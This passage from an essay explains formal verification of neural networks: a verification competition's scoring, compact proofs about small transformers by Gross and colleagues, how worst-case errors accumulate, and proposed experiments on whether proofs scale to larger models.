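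Many of the properties are also local. They require that small changes to one particular image not change its label. Proving this is useful, but it doesn't explain how the network recognises the image. Other properties are closer to what an engineer would want. One long-standing set consists of ten rules about the advice that 45 small networks give aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the original proofs took days, while the competition allows about two minutes for each.

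Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition, a program loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. A program that claims a property fails must supply an input that shows it. If it claims the property holds, the claim is accepted unless another program finds such an input. Some problems therefore contain deliberately hidden failures, to catch programs that claim to have proved a false property. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers but real computers round them.

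### From understanding to a guarantee

None of this requires understanding the network. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, relied on knowing how their small transformers find the largest of four numbers. The transformers give larger numbers more weight and copy them to the output, and the last number in the sequence also has a small direct effect.

Each proof combines a computation that produces a number from a model's weights with an argument that, for any model of this design, the accuracy is at least that number. Where the explanation leaves something out, the computation assumes the worst case. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be weak.

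The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. A shorter one uses the fact that attention averages the numbers it reads. To cover the sequence (3, 50, 20, 7), it checks sequences with the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, such as (3, 50, 3, 7) and (20, 50, 20, 7). If the model is right on all such sequences, it must also be right on (3, 50, 20, 7), which mixes them. The proof then has to check triples of numbers (the largest, the last and one other) instead of every sequence of four.

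A proof can be shorter still if it goes through pairs, but it must then bound some effects separately. Adding those bounds can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one effect is y and another is −y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. Their sum is z, which is at least −1, but adding their separate minimums, 0 and −11, gives a bound of −11. If we know that the second effect depends mainly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first effect. The first effect becomes 0, the remainder is z, and the bound is −1. Knowing what an effect depends on has improved the guarantee with almost no extra work.

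Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, most of which combined such tricks. The last column of the table shows how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model fully, assuming the proof is right about its structure.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Go through triples | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
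| Go through pairs, moving averages | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Go through pairs, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and among proofs of the same length, a more accurate explanation gave a better guarantee. Many of the short proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of the number being read. In a typical model, this pattern was 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Models with a larger ratio tended to have better guarantees. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the differences in the guarantee between models.

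This is the most convincing link so far between understanding a network and proving something about it. But the models have one layer of attention and no ordinary neurons, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

### How small errors add up

Every explanation of a trained network leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 effects, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.01. The total will typically be about 0.1 if the directions are random, but it will be 1 if they are all the same. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof can't guarantee any answer. The worst case also grows with depth. If each layer could at worst triple the error it receives, an error of 0.01 could reach 590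 after ten layers.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer model, where the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product worked well, but when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why errors in a network don't build up. In that case, an explanation could pass every experiment and still prove almost nothing. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, and ARC's mechanistic estimates are one such weaker substitute for proof.

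Later work has nevertheless obtained strong guarantees for some models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements in which every step can be undone. Modular addition is one example. Another is the set of six turns and flips that fit an equilateral triangle back into its own outline, where the order of the moves can change the result.

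Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. The 2024 paper proposed a third explanation and turned all three into proofs about accuracy. The new explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs, and for a substantial fraction of the models, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy.

Proofs can therefore help to choose between rival explanations, which has been difficult to do with experiments for modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any source, because the length of the proof measures an explanation's simplicity and the guarantee measures its accuracy. A good grade is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad grade may mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody has found a better proof.

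### Cheaper proofs and properties that nobody can state

AI is greatly reducing the work needed to prove things about ordinary software. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct took 20 person-years. When a language model writes a proof like this, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

AI can also help build tools for neural networks. Anthropic's model Claude largely built vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 competition, over two months under the direction of two researchers. According to Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck includes a branch-and-bound method that may be new. Agents like Claude could try far more than 102 proof strategies on a model. That would help where a good proof exists and nobody has had time to find it, but not where errors have no short reason to cancel.

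Making proofs easier to produce also helps only if someone can state exactly what property to prove. Programmers can define exactly what it means for a program to crash with a memory error, or for a number to be the largest of four, but nobody has an exact definition of giving sound medical advice or not deceiving a user.

The competition's text problems show the limits of using a substitute. In one problem, about medical safety, the researchers reworded each sentence in ways that were meant to keep its meaning, converted all the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. A verifier can prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label, but not that every rewording with the same meaning falls inside the box, or that every point inside stands for a sentence with that meaning. Software written by people has a similar gap between what they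 intend and what they specify, but for a language model the gap covers most of the behaviour people worry about.

### Making the networks larger until the proofs fail

Researchers could test whether accumulated errors are a real barrier by training transformers with one, two, four and eight layers on tasks with exact answers, such as group operations. AI agents would get each model's weights and a fixed budget to find proofs of its accuracy. Half of the agents would also get the best available explanation of the model, already tested by interventions. A proof would count if it guaranteed at least nine-tenths of the model's true accuracy using at most a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to run the model on every input.

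If the agents with explanations kept succeeding as the models grew, and the agents without them failed, understanding would be what makes proofs possible, and proof would be a realistic standard for larger networks. If both groups succeeded, proofs would not need human explanations. If both groups failed from two or four layers upward, even though the explanations still passed their experiments, Gross and colleagues would probably be right about errors, and typical-case estimates would be the most we could expect.

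Properties that nobody can state need a different test. Researchers could train pairs of models, prove a substitute property, such as the sentence boxes, for one model in each pair, and pay people to find inputs that make either model break the intended rule. If the models with proofs failed as often as those without, the proofs would be correct but useless for showing that a model follows the intended rule.
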